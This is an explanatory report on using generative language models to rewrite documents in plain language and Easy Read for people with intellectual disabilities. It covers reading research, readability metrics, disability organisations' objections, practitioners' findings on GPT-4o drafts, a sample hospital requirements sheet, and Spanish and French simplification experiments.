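# Aligning generative models to readers with intellectual disabilities, and who judges whether it worked

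## The readers, the text formats and the measures used

Intellectual disability is a lasting limitation in reasoning and everyday skills that begins before adulthood. People with intellectual disabilities get the same letters from hospitals, employers and tax offices as everyone else, but much of that writing is too hard for them. Since the 1980s, disability organisations have pressed for easier versions and written many themselves. Generative language models, programs that produce text in response to written requests, now do part of this rewriting. People with intellectual disabilities are seldom among those whose judgments of the results are used to train or test the models.

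### Who the readers are

*Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), sets three conditions for intellectual disability. The first is a significant limitation in intellectual functioning, which covers learning, reasoning and problem solving. An IQ score of around 70, or as high as 75, points to such a limitation. The second is a significant limitation in adaptive behaviour, meaning the skills of daily life, such as handling money and time and avoiding being victimised. The third is that the condition began before the age of 22. *The READ-IT study protocol for a feasibility randomised controlled trial* notes that health and social care services in the United Kingdom call intellectual disability a "learning disability". Americans generally use that term for other conditions, such as dyslexia.

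The American Psychiatric Association estimates that about 1% of the population has an intellectual disability. Disability Scoop's *How Common Is Intellectual Disability Among Adults?* (2024) reports that 0.95% of Americans between their early 20s and early 40s had one in 2021, or 818,564 people. For the United Kingdom, AbilityNet's *What is Easy Read?* (2025), a guide from a charity that advises on accessible technology, gives 1.5 million people, more than 2% of the population. The gap is probably due more to differences in who gets diagnosed and who does the counting than to a real difference between the countries.

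Clinicians grade intellectual disability as mild, moderate, severe or profound, and the American Psychiatric Association puts about 85% of people in the mild group. Reading ability follows these grades closely. In *Reading skills among students with intellectual disabilities*, Ratz and Lenhard (2013) analysed questionnaires in which teachers at special schools in Bavaria reported the reading stage of 1,629 students aged 6 to 21. Students at the logographic stage recognise a word by its look, as they would a logo. At the alphabetic stage, they match letters to sounds and work through the word bit by bit. At the orthographic stage, they take in larger groups of letters at once, and reading becomes fluent.

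| Severity, as rated by teachers | Does not read | Logographic | Alphabetic | Orthographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.6% | 3.6% | 35.8% | 59.0% |
| Moderate | 14.6% | 9.7% | 45.5% | 30.2% |
| Severe | 66.5% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 4.6% |
| Profound | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| All students | 29.3% | 6.8% | 31.9% | 32.0% |

Only a third of the students in the bottom row had a mild disability, because severe disabilities are much more common in special schools than in the wider population. Ratz and Lenhard cite a psychiatric breakdown of intellectual disability as 85% mild, 10% moderate and 5% severe or profound. If the students' reading rates at each level of severity held for that mix, about 7% would not read at all and just over half would read fluently. The share of non-readers therefore depends heavily on whom a text is for, and a leaflet for care home residents has a very different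 audience from a national tax letter.

The figures may also be too high for readers of English, because German spelling is more regular and so easier to sound out. Ratz and Lenhard mention an earlier study of 132 students in Texas in which only 22% met the full criteria for "minimal literacy". The stages describe decoding, the turning of print into words, and a student can decode a sentence aloud without understanding it.

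Many people reach adulthood without basic reading skills, according to the READ-IT protocol. In *Teaching Early Reading Skills to Adults With Intellectual Disabilities*, Denne, Moody and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which adults kept learning to read, though more slowly, and find no support for the common belief that progress stops. People also read more than print, and AbilityNet notes that pictures can help those who cannot read words at all. More than a third of students with intellectual disabilities read at neither the alphabetic nor the orthographic stage. In *Enhanced reading*, Ratz describes a broader concept of reading that is meant to match these students' skills and has been common in Germany since the 1970s.

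Expression varies as much as reading does. People with severe disabilities may communicate by gestures, objects, sounds, signs, pictures or the output of a device. *Developing a theory of change to improve the implementation of communication support* cites a review of intervention studies with children and adults who had severe intellectual disabilities. The review classed 66.4% of participants as pre-linguistic, meaning they did not yet use formal, symbolic language, and only 6% used multiple spontaneous words. Many people in this group depend on others to interpret what they mean, so if anyone asks for their opinion of a text, another person usually conveys it.

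All of these people can be readers under ISO's *Plain language* (2023), the international standard on clear writing. It defines a reader as anyone who uses a document by sight, hearing or touch, even if another person or a device reads it aloud to them.

### Plain language and Easy Read

Under the ISO standard, communication is in plain language when its wording, structure and design are so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Plain language suits a general audience, and the standard distinguishes it from easy language, which is for people who have difficulty with reading comprehension. Easy Read, the best-known form of easy language in English, combines short sentences, explanations of difficult words and supporting pictures. People with intellectual disabilities usually check the result before publication.

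SARTAC's *Writing Easy Read Content* (2023), a guide from an American resource centre for self-advocates (people with disabilities who speak up for their own rights), distinguishes plain language from Easy Read. Plain language is written at a fifth- to sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of an American child of 10 to 12. It allows paragraphs and more than one idea per sentence, and does not need pictures. Easy Read is written at a third- to fourth-grade level and keeps as far as possible to one idea per sentence. Each sentence is its own paragraph, with a picture next to it.

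AbilityNet places plain language in the middle of a spectrum from standard text to Easy Read. In the United States, some advocates use "plain language" more loosely, to include texts made specifically for people with intellectual disabilities. Monteleone, Smith and Weintraub, in *Plain Language*, treat it as a family of approaches with no single set of rules. They note that researchers often cannot tell what a group did to a text before calling it plain, so they cannot compare one group's texts with another's. Easy Read has published guidelines, but AbilityNet notes that there is no legal standard its producers must follow.

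Both formats serve the wider aim of cognitive accessibility. AccessibleEU's *A general approach to cognitive accessibility* follows another ISO standard in defining this as the extent to which people with the widest range of cognitive characteristics and capabilities can use a product, service or building to achieve their goals. A United Nations presentation on adapting treaty documents describes plain language as reaching a wide audience that includes some people with disabilities but not all, and recommends Easy Read for people with intellectual disabilities.

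The treaty behind that work, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, is a convenient specimen because it exists at every level of difficulty. The New Zealand government's page, Office for Disability Issues' *Read the Convention*, offers it in full, in plain English and in Easy Read. One sentence of Article 7 begins "In all actions concerning children with disabilities" and goes on: "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration." In the plain-language version on the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* page, the sentence becomes "Anything concerning children with disabilities must be done for the good of the child." An Easy Read version that follows SARTAC's rules might look like this:

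| Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A group of children, one using a wheelchair | Some children have disabilities. |
| Adults talking at a table | Adults make decisions about these children. |
| An adult listening to a child | They must think about what is best for the child. |
| A large tick beside the child | This is one of the most important things to think about. |

No group of readers has checked these four lines, so they illustrate the format and no more.

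The treaty makes the child's interests "a primary consideration", which means they weigh heavily alongside other considerations. The Minnesota version omits this weighing and states an unqualified duty. Women With Disabilities Australia's plain English guide, *United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2020), calls the child's good "the most important thing", which ranks it above everything else. Readers could easily follow each version but come away with different ideas of the law.

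### How a model learns to rewrite

Text simplification is the task of rewriting a text so that it is easier to understand while keeping its meaning. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. These estimates depend on a very large set of internal numbers, the model's parameters, which developers first set by training the model on a huge body of general text. The easiest way to adapt the model is by instruction, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts the rules of Easy Read into the request, perhaps with a few sample rewrites. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect original texts with good rewrites of them and train the model further, changing its parameters until it gives those rewrites a high probability. They can then train it on people's choices. The model produces two versions of the same text, a person (the annotator)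 picks one, and the developers store both versions with the choice as a preference pair. Training on many such pairs, often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), makes outputs like the chosen ones more likely and outputs like the rejected ones less likely.

People's ideas of a good text shape each stage, through the rules in the request, the sample rewrites and the annotators' choices. The process does not require any of these people to have an intellectual disability.

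### Scores that a computer can calculate

Developers want a number they can recompute every time the model changes, and three such numbers recur in work on text simplification. The oldest is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade at which a person could read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

For a single sentence of 12 words and 16 syllables, the first term is 0.39 × 12 = 4.68. The second is 11.8 × 16/12, or about 15.73. Together they make 20.41, and subtracting 15.59 leaves a grade of about 4.8.

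The same formula gives the treaty's sentence on children a grade of 13.7, the Minnesota version 9.3 and the four Easy Read lines 4.6. This order is sensible, but the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. Because the Easy Read text is so short, the five-syllable word "disabilities" alone adds about a grade and a half, although many of the intended readers will have heard it all their lives. If the third line read "They must not think about what is best for the child", the meaning would be reversed and the grade would fall slightly, to 4.5. Putting the words of each line in random order would not change the grade.

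The other two scores need a reference, which is a human rewrite of the same text. SARI compares which words the model and the human writer each added, kept and deleted. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, and measures how closely the words of the output match those of the reference, so a synonym can earn nearly full credit.

Flesch-Kincaid, SARI and BERTScore are all calculated without testing whether readers understand the text. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues fitted the Flesch-Kincaid formula to reading tests in 1975, but they tested US Navy personnel. SARI and BERTScore reward resemblance to a reference text, so a text can score well by repeating the reference writer's mistakes. By contrast, the ISO standard treats plain language as a matter of how successfully readers can use a document, and describes readability formulas as "mechanical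 measures".

### Three meanings of success

A claim that a rewritten text works may mean that readers understand it, that they prefer it, or that it is faithful to its source. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Readers can show that they understood a text by, for example, answering a question about it, explaining it to someone or acting on it. Denne and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that Easy Read helps some people but does not automatically improve understanding. According to Monteleone and colleagues, plain language works best for people with intellectual disabilities when someone reads it with them or answers their questions. A good test result may therefore be partly due to the helper.

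Readers show their preferences through what they choose or say they like. One Easy Read user told AbilityNet, "When I see the Easy Read logo, it makes me feel happy". A person who feels welcome is more likely to pick up a document, but this comment doesn't show whether she understood what was inside. A model trained on readers' choices will learn to produce what they like, so a separate check is needed to find out whether they understand it better.

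A text is true to its source when it keeps what the original asserts and adds nothing false. Simplifying involves some loss. AbilityNet tells writers to leave out anything that does not support the main message, but warns that decisions about words, omissions and emphasis "will inevitably change the document". Monteleone and colleagues mention one study which found that plain language changes the message too much. The intended readers can rarely detect such changes because the original was too hard for them, so someone else who can read both texts usually has to check the rewrite against its source.

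## Deciding whether to use a model and setting its requirements

An organisation that needs an easier version of a document has four options. It can have a model write a draft for human editors to correct, publish a model's text unedited, leave readers to put the original into a chatbot themselves, or have people do all the writing. The options differ mainly in who, if anyone, compares the new text with the original before a reader relies on it.

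The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How Plain Language Empowers People With Disabilities* (2024) describes a disability group whose website explains bills before the legislatures of 14 southern US states. AI drafts summaries of the bills, and the group's staff check them. Eye-Able, which sells accessibility tools for websites, instead shows generated text directly to readers. Its plain-language feature follows the principles of Easy Language "but automates them without manual review". Customers can adjust the text, but a visitor may well be the first person to read it.

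### The argument over using a model at all

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by and for autistic people, has long written plain-language and Easy Read material. In July 2025 it published a statement, *ASAN Says No*, against using generative AI for this work. Its newsletter that month reports that AI programs made "big mistakes" when ASAN told them to write in plain language, but it doesn't name the programs or describe the mistakes. According to *Beyond Readability Metrics*, by Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, the statement warns of errors, changed meanings and missing details, and of texts that look simpler but are less accurate or less usable.

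That objection weakens as models improve, and the models of late 2026 are much better than any ASAN could have tested. ASAN's other objection, in the newsletter, is that "plain language works because disabled people are part of writing it." Even a model that made no mistakes would take over work that disabled people now do partly from their own experience of texts that excluded them.

Some of that work is paid. In *We want to understand the world we live in*, Šveřepa and El Amrani write about it from Inclusion Europe, which campaigns for people with intellectual disabilities and their families. El Amrani, a self-advocate, has edited easy-to-read texts there for more than 15 years and has used the skills in public speaking and board work. They expect that AI could leave fewer such jobs, but also that it will produce many more easy-to-read texts, which people with intellectual disabilities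 should then review. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how much the reviewers can change. Someone who first sees a finished draft can correct a word, but probably wasn't involved in deciding what the document should cover.

Rodgers makes the opposite case in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*. A plain-language document gives everyone the same explanation, and a reader who gets stuck cannot ask it questions. With a chatbot, a person reading a guide to benefits can ask what "means-tested" means, ask for an example, and ask how the rule affects their own payments. They can do this in private, at their own pace, as often as they like. Drafts also cost so little that an organisation can have fifty of them. Rodgers bases this on conversations with disabled people and cites no trial. Rodgers is Microsoft's director of disability policy, and the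 article recommends Microsoft's products.

The article calls human review "nonnegotiable", especially for texts about rights, benefits and the law. But no one reviews the answers when a person privately asks a chatbot about benefits, so the use Rodgers is most enthusiastic about lacks this safeguard.

The Easy Read version that follows the article, which Rodgers generated with AI, overstates one point and omits another. The original says that a European law requires product instructions and documentation to be understandable. The Easy Read version says the law covers "information" in general, which is a much broader claim. The original also acknowledges that some disability organisations think nobody should use AI for accessible communication. The Easy Read version leaves this out, so the people most affected by the dispute would not learn about it from that version.

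Freyer, Kempt and Klöser (2024), in *Easy-read and large language models*, take a position between ASAN and Rodgers. They accept that automatic simplification could let people depend less on others, join public debate and read for pleasure, and they regard lowering these barriers as a duty of justice. Their most original worry is that a model would not screen texts as a human helper does. A carer who explains a letter also notices if it is a scam. A model that turns the same letter into short, friendly sentences removes that check and may make the scam more persuasive. They admit that such screening is paternalistic and do not treat its loss as purely bad.

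They also ask who is responsible when a mistranslated letter from the tax office costs someone money, which may have no clear answer if no person approved the text. The risks are greater when a model writes new text to answer a question, because there is no original to check it against and the sources that could reveal a mistake are usually too hard for the reader to understand.

Human writers lose information as well. Freyer and colleagues compare several rewrites of a sentence about the US president's veto:

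| Version | When Congress can overrule the president |
|---|---|
| Original | With a two-thirds majority in both Houses |
| Easy Read by a person | "if many people in Congress say 'yes'" |
| Easy Read by GPT-3.5 | "if most of the lawmakers agree" |
| Easy Read by a model fine-tuned for simplification | "If 2 thirds of the people in Congress vote in favor" |

The person's version is vague but not false, while GPT-3.5's is false because 51% is "most". The fine-tuned model keeps the fraction, but elsewhere it adds that the president cannot veto part of a law, which is true but not in the original. All these models are old, so the comparison doesn't show how often a current one would make such errors. It does mean that a fair test should check human rewrites in the same way.

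### Choosing between the options

Freyer and colleagues recommend that models assist carers rather than replace them, and that developers build tools for particular purposes, such as official letters. They want everyone to have access once developers have reliably solved the technical problems.

Writing everything by hand also makes readers wait. Camden Council, in London, takes up to 20 working days to produce an Easy Read document after the department agrees a summary. THIIS's *AI-powered reading tool created in collaboration with people with learning disabilities launches* quotes a complaint from Photosymbols that important messages often reach people with learning disabilities weeks or months after everyone else. Photosymbols sells a faster AI tool, but Šveřepa and El Amrani, who have nothing to sell, also object to late versions. When a public consultation has a deadline, a late version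 gives its readers less time to reply than other people had.

The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do and what the reader would have without the model. For a letter about surgery, benefits or a court date, someone who knows the subject needs to compare the draft with the original. For a film review or a neighbour's email that nobody would otherwise simplify, a chatbot's imperfect version is probably better than nothing, and Kumar and colleagues argue that campaigning against such use would itself be paternalistic. Direct publication is the hardest to defend for anything important, because a text on a hospital's website carries the hospital's authority even if nobody there has read it, while a person who asks a chatbot at least knows where the answer came from.

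Organisations can also treat readers' personal use of a model as an excuse not to write plain-language versions. Smith, Weintraub and Monteleone, in *Plain Language's Role in Knowledge Translation*, insist that organisations are responsible for making these versions and for planning the time, training and money. A council that tells residents to paste its letters into a chatbot shifts the work and the risk of error to the people least able to spot mistakes.

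### Published rules and where they come from

An organisation that decides to use a model has to specify what a good text is. The quickest way is to copy a published set of rules, but these sets differ greatly in what they are based on.

Inclusion Europe and its partners wrote the best-known European rules, *Information for All*, more than 20 years ago, and translators have since put them into 19 languages. The rules call for concrete words, short sentences, consistent vocabulary and a clear structure. Šveřepa and El Amrani base their defence of the rules on long experience, not a trial. They also describe organisations publishing texts that only imitate Easy Read. Some of these texts have its short lines, and even Inclusion Europe's logo, but follow hardly any of the other rules. Others tell readers that a report exists but not what is in it. When Inclusion Europe complains, some publishers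 only remove the logo. A model could produce both kinds of text in seconds, and the second kind could meet a list of requirements that covered only sentence length and layout.

In the United Kingdom, a working group has been writing common standards since 2024. According to Disability Equality Scotland's *UK Easy Read Standards*, the group has over 50 members from more than 30 organisations, with writers and readers working together. It has been testing its draft with Easy Read users since September 2025, and it scheduled a revision for August 2026 and publication for October. The standards aim to describe "the most usual way of doing things" when writing Easy Read in the UK. This should make documents more consistent, which helps people who rely on a familiar format, but the most usual way may not be the one readers understand best. According to Disability Equality Scotland's *Our Easy Read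 Standards Project*, the group accepts that there is no single correct way to write Easy Read and expects writers to work closely with their own readers.

Photosymbols makes a stronger claim for its own standard, which Wikipedia's article *Easy read* calls the first evidence-based Easy Read standard. The company published it in January 2026, drawing on research called the Newton Project, which involved over 100 people with learning disabilities from more than 20 self-advocacy organisations. That is a lot of people for this field, but which rules the research supports depends on whether they chose pictures they liked or answered questions about what they had read. Photosymbols also has a commercial interest, because its AI tool, EasyMaker, produces the kind of document that the standard would be used to judge. An organisation thinking of adopting the standard should first ask the company for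 the study, to find out which versions participants compared, whether anyone tested their understanding, and who analysed the results.

Public bodies may have less freedom to choose. Scottish Government's *Easy read* guidance requires people to train with an accredited organisation before they create Easy Read documents, and to publish each one beside an accessible plain English version. Presumably, a department that used a model would still need a trained person in charge. NHS England's *Accessible Information Standard* aims to ensure that disabled people can understand information about health and social care and get the communication support they need, and a hospital under that standard cannot treat an easier letter as optional.

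### What practitioners found wrong with a model's drafts

Kumar and colleagues studied how people who write plain language for a living judge it, and presented the study in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In August and September 2025, they held discussions with 11 practitioners from three US disability organisations. Organisation A is a state council on developmental disabilities, Organisation B explains bills and ballot measures in over a dozen states, and Organisation C is a national network of university centres. At least one of the 11, at Organisation C, had an intellectual or developmental disability.

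Five of the practitioners then chose 12 documents that their organisations had already simplified. The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to simplify the original versions, and the practitioners commented aloud as they read the results.

| Problem | Documents affected |
|---|---|
| Technical terms without a definition | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Inaccuracy or changed meaning | 42% (5 of 12) |
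| Structure that did not suit the organisation | 33% (4 of 12) |
| Lost information | 25% (3 of 12) |

One original text defined second-degree murder partly as a killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another". In GPT-4o's version, the offence "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more", which would give readers a wrong idea of the law. Organisation B also objects to "and more" because it wants every item listed and explained.

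The researchers instructed GPT-4o to define any technical term it kept, but the practitioners found 54 terms that needed explaining, and the model had defined none of them. It also condensed material despite an instruction not to summarise. A model may not follow every instruction, so someone has to check the output against each one.

Some of the structural problems may have come from the request, which specified headings. Organisation B avoids headings in its explanations of bills because its readers do better with a plain list, so the model may have been following its instructions correctly when the practitioners marked it down. A developer who saw only the 33% might try to improve the model, when it would be easier to ask the organisation for its house rules first.

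These percentages come from a small test of one model, which was already over a year old and is now far behind the best. The practitioners knew a machine had produced the text, and they compared it with their own organisations' versions, which did not go through the same review. Two researchers sorted the comments into the four types with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but this does not show whether different practitioners would have found the same faults.

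In the discussions, organisations described the work of checking drafts, which error rates don't measure. An employee of Organisation A could fix the jargon in a draft, but said "the time I save on sentence structure, I lose on verification and definition work". Organisation B stopped using AI because checking the output took more effort than the AI saved, although the workflow it described still includes two automated drafting tools. Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Organizational Plain Language Priorities*, their plain-language summary of the study, that AI was not good at plain language but could help an expert get started. An organisation can test whether this holds for its own documents by timing a few with the model and a few without it, including the time spent checking. If checking becomes suspiciously quick, the editors may have begun to trust the drafts too much,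 as people often do with automated advice.

### Are the targets wrong or the documents too hard?

Kumar and colleagues also ran 28 automatic measures on 33 pairs of documents, each an original and a plain-language version that an organisation had published or supplied. The mean Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends only on the length of words and sentences, fell from 14.7 for the originals to 10.2 for the plain-language versions. Published guidelines set targets between grades 3 and 8. Only 10 of the 33 plain-language versions scored at grade 8 or below, one scored at grade 6 or below, and none scored at grade 5 or below.

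| Source of the documents | Number | Own target | Mean grade | Words per sentence | Sentences over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 8 | Grade 6 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 34.8% |
| Organisation B | 11 | Grade 5 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 40.6% |
| ASAN | 5 | Not given | 7.5 | 14.1 | 14.7% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 9 | Not given | 8.9 | 13.3 | 18.3% |

(The overall figure of 10.2 is the average of these four means. Counting every document equally gives about 10.5.)

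Even so, the practitioners considered their documents successful and reported good feedback. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets leave out what matters. A text about disability policy needs terms such as "federal appropriation", and a writer who keeps the term and explains it may get a worse score than one who cuts it. The documents did well on other measures, with all four groups using more than 92% common words, as the guidelines recommend, and very little passive voice. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier study that raises some doubt about the basis for the guidelines. In that study, commonly recommended changes, such as swapping in more frequent words, did not reliably help readers with intellectual disabilities draw inferences from a text.

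The other possibility is that the documents are too hard. Organisations A and B missed their own targets. At Organisation A, simplifying lowered the mean grade only from 14.6 to 13.3, and more than a third of the sentences in the simplified versions still had over 20 words. ASAN also writes about policy, and its documents averaged grade 7.5, so the subject alone does not require grade 13. However, a fact sheet is easier to simplify than a budget report. The good feedback is also weak evidence. Organisation A heard from members of its own council, who have experience of such papers and staff to help them, and people who gave up reading are unlikely to have sent feedback.

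Measurement errors may partly explain the high grades. The researchers' software found an average of no headings in the simplified documents of all four groups, and 625 words per paragraph in Organisation A's, which suggests that it lost some of the layout when it read the files. If it also counted several bullet points without full stops as one long sentence, the grades came out too high. Organisation B writes its explanations of bills as lists. If its sentences averaged 12 words instead of 21.3, its mean grade would drop from 11.1 to about 7.5. At the same sentence length, Organisation A's would still be nearly 10, because its words are longer.

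The targets may well be a poor guide to understanding, and many of the documents may also be too hard. The study can't settle this because it didn't test what readers understood, as Kumar and colleagues make clear. Researchers could settle it by writing two versions of a single bill with the same facts, one in the organisation's usual style and one that meets the target, and testing both with readers who don't sit on any council. Until someone runs that test, an organisation has no good reason to reject a draft only because it scores grade 9, or to publish a 30-word sentence because the experts are happy with it.

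### A requirements sheet for a hospital letter

The organisation can now list its requirements for the model and name the person who may change each one. Naming someone matters because requirements conflict. For example, a model may be unable to explain every term and also keep every sentence short. The developer will notice the conflict first and will be tempted to drop whichever rule is harder to meet.

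The sample below is for an English hospital's letter inviting a patient to a scan under sedation. The panel is a group of people with intellectual disabilities whom the hospital pays to review its letters. The rules on sentences, pictures and type size come from Patient Information Forum's *Easy Read Matters poster* (2023), which also requires enough detail for an informed decision. The line on lists comes from Organisation B's rule. A real hospital would need to develop its own version with its patients and staff.

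| Line | Requirement | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | The model drafts, a trained editor corrects, and a clinician approves | The head of patient information, with the panel |
| Format | What this patient needs: Easy Read, audio or a phone call | The patient |
| Facts to keep | Date, time, place, rules on eating and drinking, risks, how to change or refuse the appointment | The clinician may add or correct facts; removing one also needs the panel's agreement |
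| Lists | Every item, never "and more" | The clinician and the editor together |
| Explained words | "Sedation" and every other word on the hospital's list, with the agreed explanation | The panel chooses the words and the wording; the clinician checks the meaning |
| Sentences | One idea and at most 15 words; nouns instead of pronouns | The editor may make an exception for accuracy; only the panel may change the rule |
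| Pictures and layout | Picture on the left, text on the right, type of 14 point or more | The panel |
| Reading grade | Record it, but do not pass or fail a letter on it | The head of patient information, after a test with readers |
| Original letter | Enclose it | The patient may decline it |
| Timing | Send the easier letter on the same day as the standard one | Nobody |
| Responsibility | The name of the clinician who approved the letter, and a number to call | Nobody |
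| Model version | Record it, and recheck a sample of letters after every change | The developer, who may change no other line |

Suppose the standard letter tells patients not to eat for six hours before the scan but lets them drink clear fluids until two hours before. A model might turn this into "Do not eat before your scan." The sentence is short, contains one idea and has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.5. A fuller version is "Do not eat for 6 hours before your scan. You can drink water until 2 hours before." That scores 2.3, so a developer who went by the grade would choose the first. But a patient who follows the first might eat breakfast three hours before being sedated for the scan, which could lead to a cancelled scan or, worse, choking.

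The fuller version also replaces "clear fluids" with "water". The panel can judge whether "clear fluids" would have confused people, but only the clinician can say whether patients need to know that they can also drink black tea.

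## Adapting a model by instructions, examples and correction

A developer can apply a requirements sheet to a model by writing the rules into the request, training the model on professional rewrites, having a program correct each draft several times, or sending doubtful drafts to an editor. These methods are quick to set up because they do not require readers to choose between texts. As a result, the standard for a good text comes from somewhere other than readers' choices, usually a guideline, a professional writer or a formula.

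### A Spanish contest and its scores

Much of the evidence comes from CLEARS, a 2025 contest in which research teams' programs rewrote Spanish news articles. *Overview of CLEARS at IberLEF 2025* (Botella-Gil, Espinosa-Zaragoza and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered the plain-language part and five the Easy Read part. The contest used 3,000 local news articles from the province of Alicante, each with a human-written version in both formats. According to the organisers' page on *evaluation metrics*, these versions were written by APSA, an organisation that adapts texts for people with disabilities. ODESIA's catalogue entry for the data, *CLEAR-2025* (2025), states that experts in text adaptation checked it and does not mention readers.

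The organisers scored each program's text in two ways. They measured its similarity to APSA's version by averaging two figures, one for how far the texts share the same words and one for how close they are in overall meaning. For the meaning figure, a language model turns each whole text into a list of numbers, and a formula compares the lists. They measured readability with the Fernández Huerta index, a Spanish relative of the Flesch-Kincaid grade on which a higher number means an easier text:

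index = 206.84 − 60 × (syllables per word) − 1.02 × (words per sentence)

The organisers published a ranking for each measure. Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen, in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, put similarity on a scale of 100 and averaged it with the index. These are the Easy Read results:

| Team | Similarity to APSA's version | Readability index | Average |
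|---|---|---|---|
| UR | 70 | 85.12 | 77.56 |
| Vicomtech | 66 | 85.44 | 75.72 |
| CardiffNLP | 71 | 77.85 | 74.43 |
| NIL-UCM | 72 | 69.40 | 70.70 |
| UNED-INEDA | 68 | 72.39 | 70.20 |

The team whose texts were most like APSA's had the worst readability, and the team whose texts were least like APSA's had the best. The average of the two measures mostly reflects readability, because the similarity figures are within 6 points of each other while the readability figures span 16.

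The readability formula was given a lot of weight, although its result depends on the software used to calculate it. Calleja and colleagues calculated an average index of 59.2 for the original articles in the Easy Read test. In *Integrating Linguistic Knowledge into Prompting Strategies for Spanish Text Simplification*, Fernández and Díaz of the NIL-UCM team calculated 75.7 for the same articles. The two programs presumably count sentences or syllables differently, and the difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst teams. Fernández and Díaz also object to the organisers' use of one index for both plain language and Easy Read, which have different aims.

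The Easy Read and plain-language examples hardly differ. Calleja and colleagues counted an average of 19.6 words per sentence in APSA's Easy Read texts and 20.0 in its plain-language texts. In an article that Fernández and Díaz print in full, the Easy Read version keeps most of the plain-language wording and divides it into short lines. Neither of the contest's measures accounts for line breaks.

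### Instructions built from guidelines

*CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego, 2025) relied on instructions alone. The team compared the model's drafts with APSA's versions and added an instruction against each new kind of mistake they found. Their final prompt, given to Google's small model Gemma 3, contained rules from Spanish and European guidelines, three sample rewrites, and an instruction to return the result in a fixed format that a program could read.

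Llama 3.2, an earlier model the Cardiff team tried, sometimes returned the original unchanged, answered in English, or returned one of the samples as if it were the rewrite. It also changed "2000 people" to "many people", so the team told it not to paraphrase numbers. For Easy Read, Vicomtech instructed its model to do nearly the opposite, avoiding percentages and complicated figures and using phrases such as "more than" or "less than". Both rules have a sensible purpose, but only Cardiff's would be safe for a letter about a debt.

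Some rules can cause errors. Cardiff's list includes rules to use simple sentences, put one main idea in each, and avoid conditionals. The rule on conditionals concerns verb forms such as "would", but a model could easily treat it as a ban on "if". The rule on simple sentences also excludes "if" clauses, because a sentence containing one is not grammatically simple. Official letters contain many conditions, and a model that followed the list closely would tend to break them up or leave them out.

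Longer instructions do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Fernández and Díaz wrote roughly 20,000 characters of rules for each format, with correct and incorrect examples. Their plain-language instructions told the model not to explain its changes, but it sometimes did. GPT-4o similarly did not follow the instruction to define technical terms in the American advocacy documents.

The choice of samples also affects the results. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Spanish Easy-to-Read Text Generation*, Plaza, Araujo and colleagues on the UNED-INEDA team tried three models with a summary of the Spanish standard and no samples, with three random samples, and with three samples close in meaning to the new article. All three models produced texts least like APSA's when they had the samples close in meaning. Vicomtech found the same with a different model, but got its best results from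 instructions with samples that shared many words with the new article. Developers should therefore test the samples as carefully as the rules.

APSA supplied the examples for all these teams, and the results were scored with formulas. None of the teams reports involving a person with an intellectual disability. The models were small and are now old, and today's best models would rarely answer in the wrong language or copy a sample. Small models are still useful because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' letters to another company.

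### Training on professional rewrites

After supervised fine-tuning on professional rewrites, a model can write in their style without long instructions. But changing every parameter takes a lot of computing power, and with only a few hundred examples the model may lose general skills.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table as it is and adds a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner tables. Training changes only the thin ones:

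new table = original table + (α/r) × B × A

B is a tall table with r columns, A is a wide table with r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The correction can't make every change to the original table, but it is often enough to change a model's style.

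Prefix-tuning leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It trains extra lists of numbers, which the model processes as if they came before the text. These lists work somewhat like an instruction, except that people can't read them.

In *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments*, Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues used both methods for French. Their collection, ETR-fr, consists of 523 pages from 11 children's books, each paired with the Easy Read version that the publisher prints on the facing page. Adaptation shortened the average page from 103 words to 46. The adapted books follow the European guidelines, which require people with cognitive impairments to help produce any text that carries the official label. Readers therefore probably had some say in these examples, but Ledoyen and colleagues don't report who they were or what they changed.

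The researchers kept two of the books for testing. A small French model, mBARThez, did about as well with LoRA as Mistral-7B, a much larger general model. mBARThez scored 41.5 on SARI and 73.7 on BERTScore, against 42.3 and 72.5 for Mistral-7B. When the researchers instead trained all of mBARThez's parameters, it scored only 34.7 and 66.0.

Children's stories are limited training material for official writing, so Ledoyen and colleagues also tested the models on 33 paragraphs from candidates' programmes in the 2022 French presidential election. The candidates' own Easy Read versions were 29% shorter than the originals. With LoRA, mBARThez shortened the texts by 35% and Mistral-7B by 8%, while a third model, Llama-2-7B, made them 9% longer. The larger models had learned to shorten stories but mostly failed to shorten political texts. The 35% figure measures only length, so it would not reveal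 whether mBARThez had changed an election promise by removing its condition.

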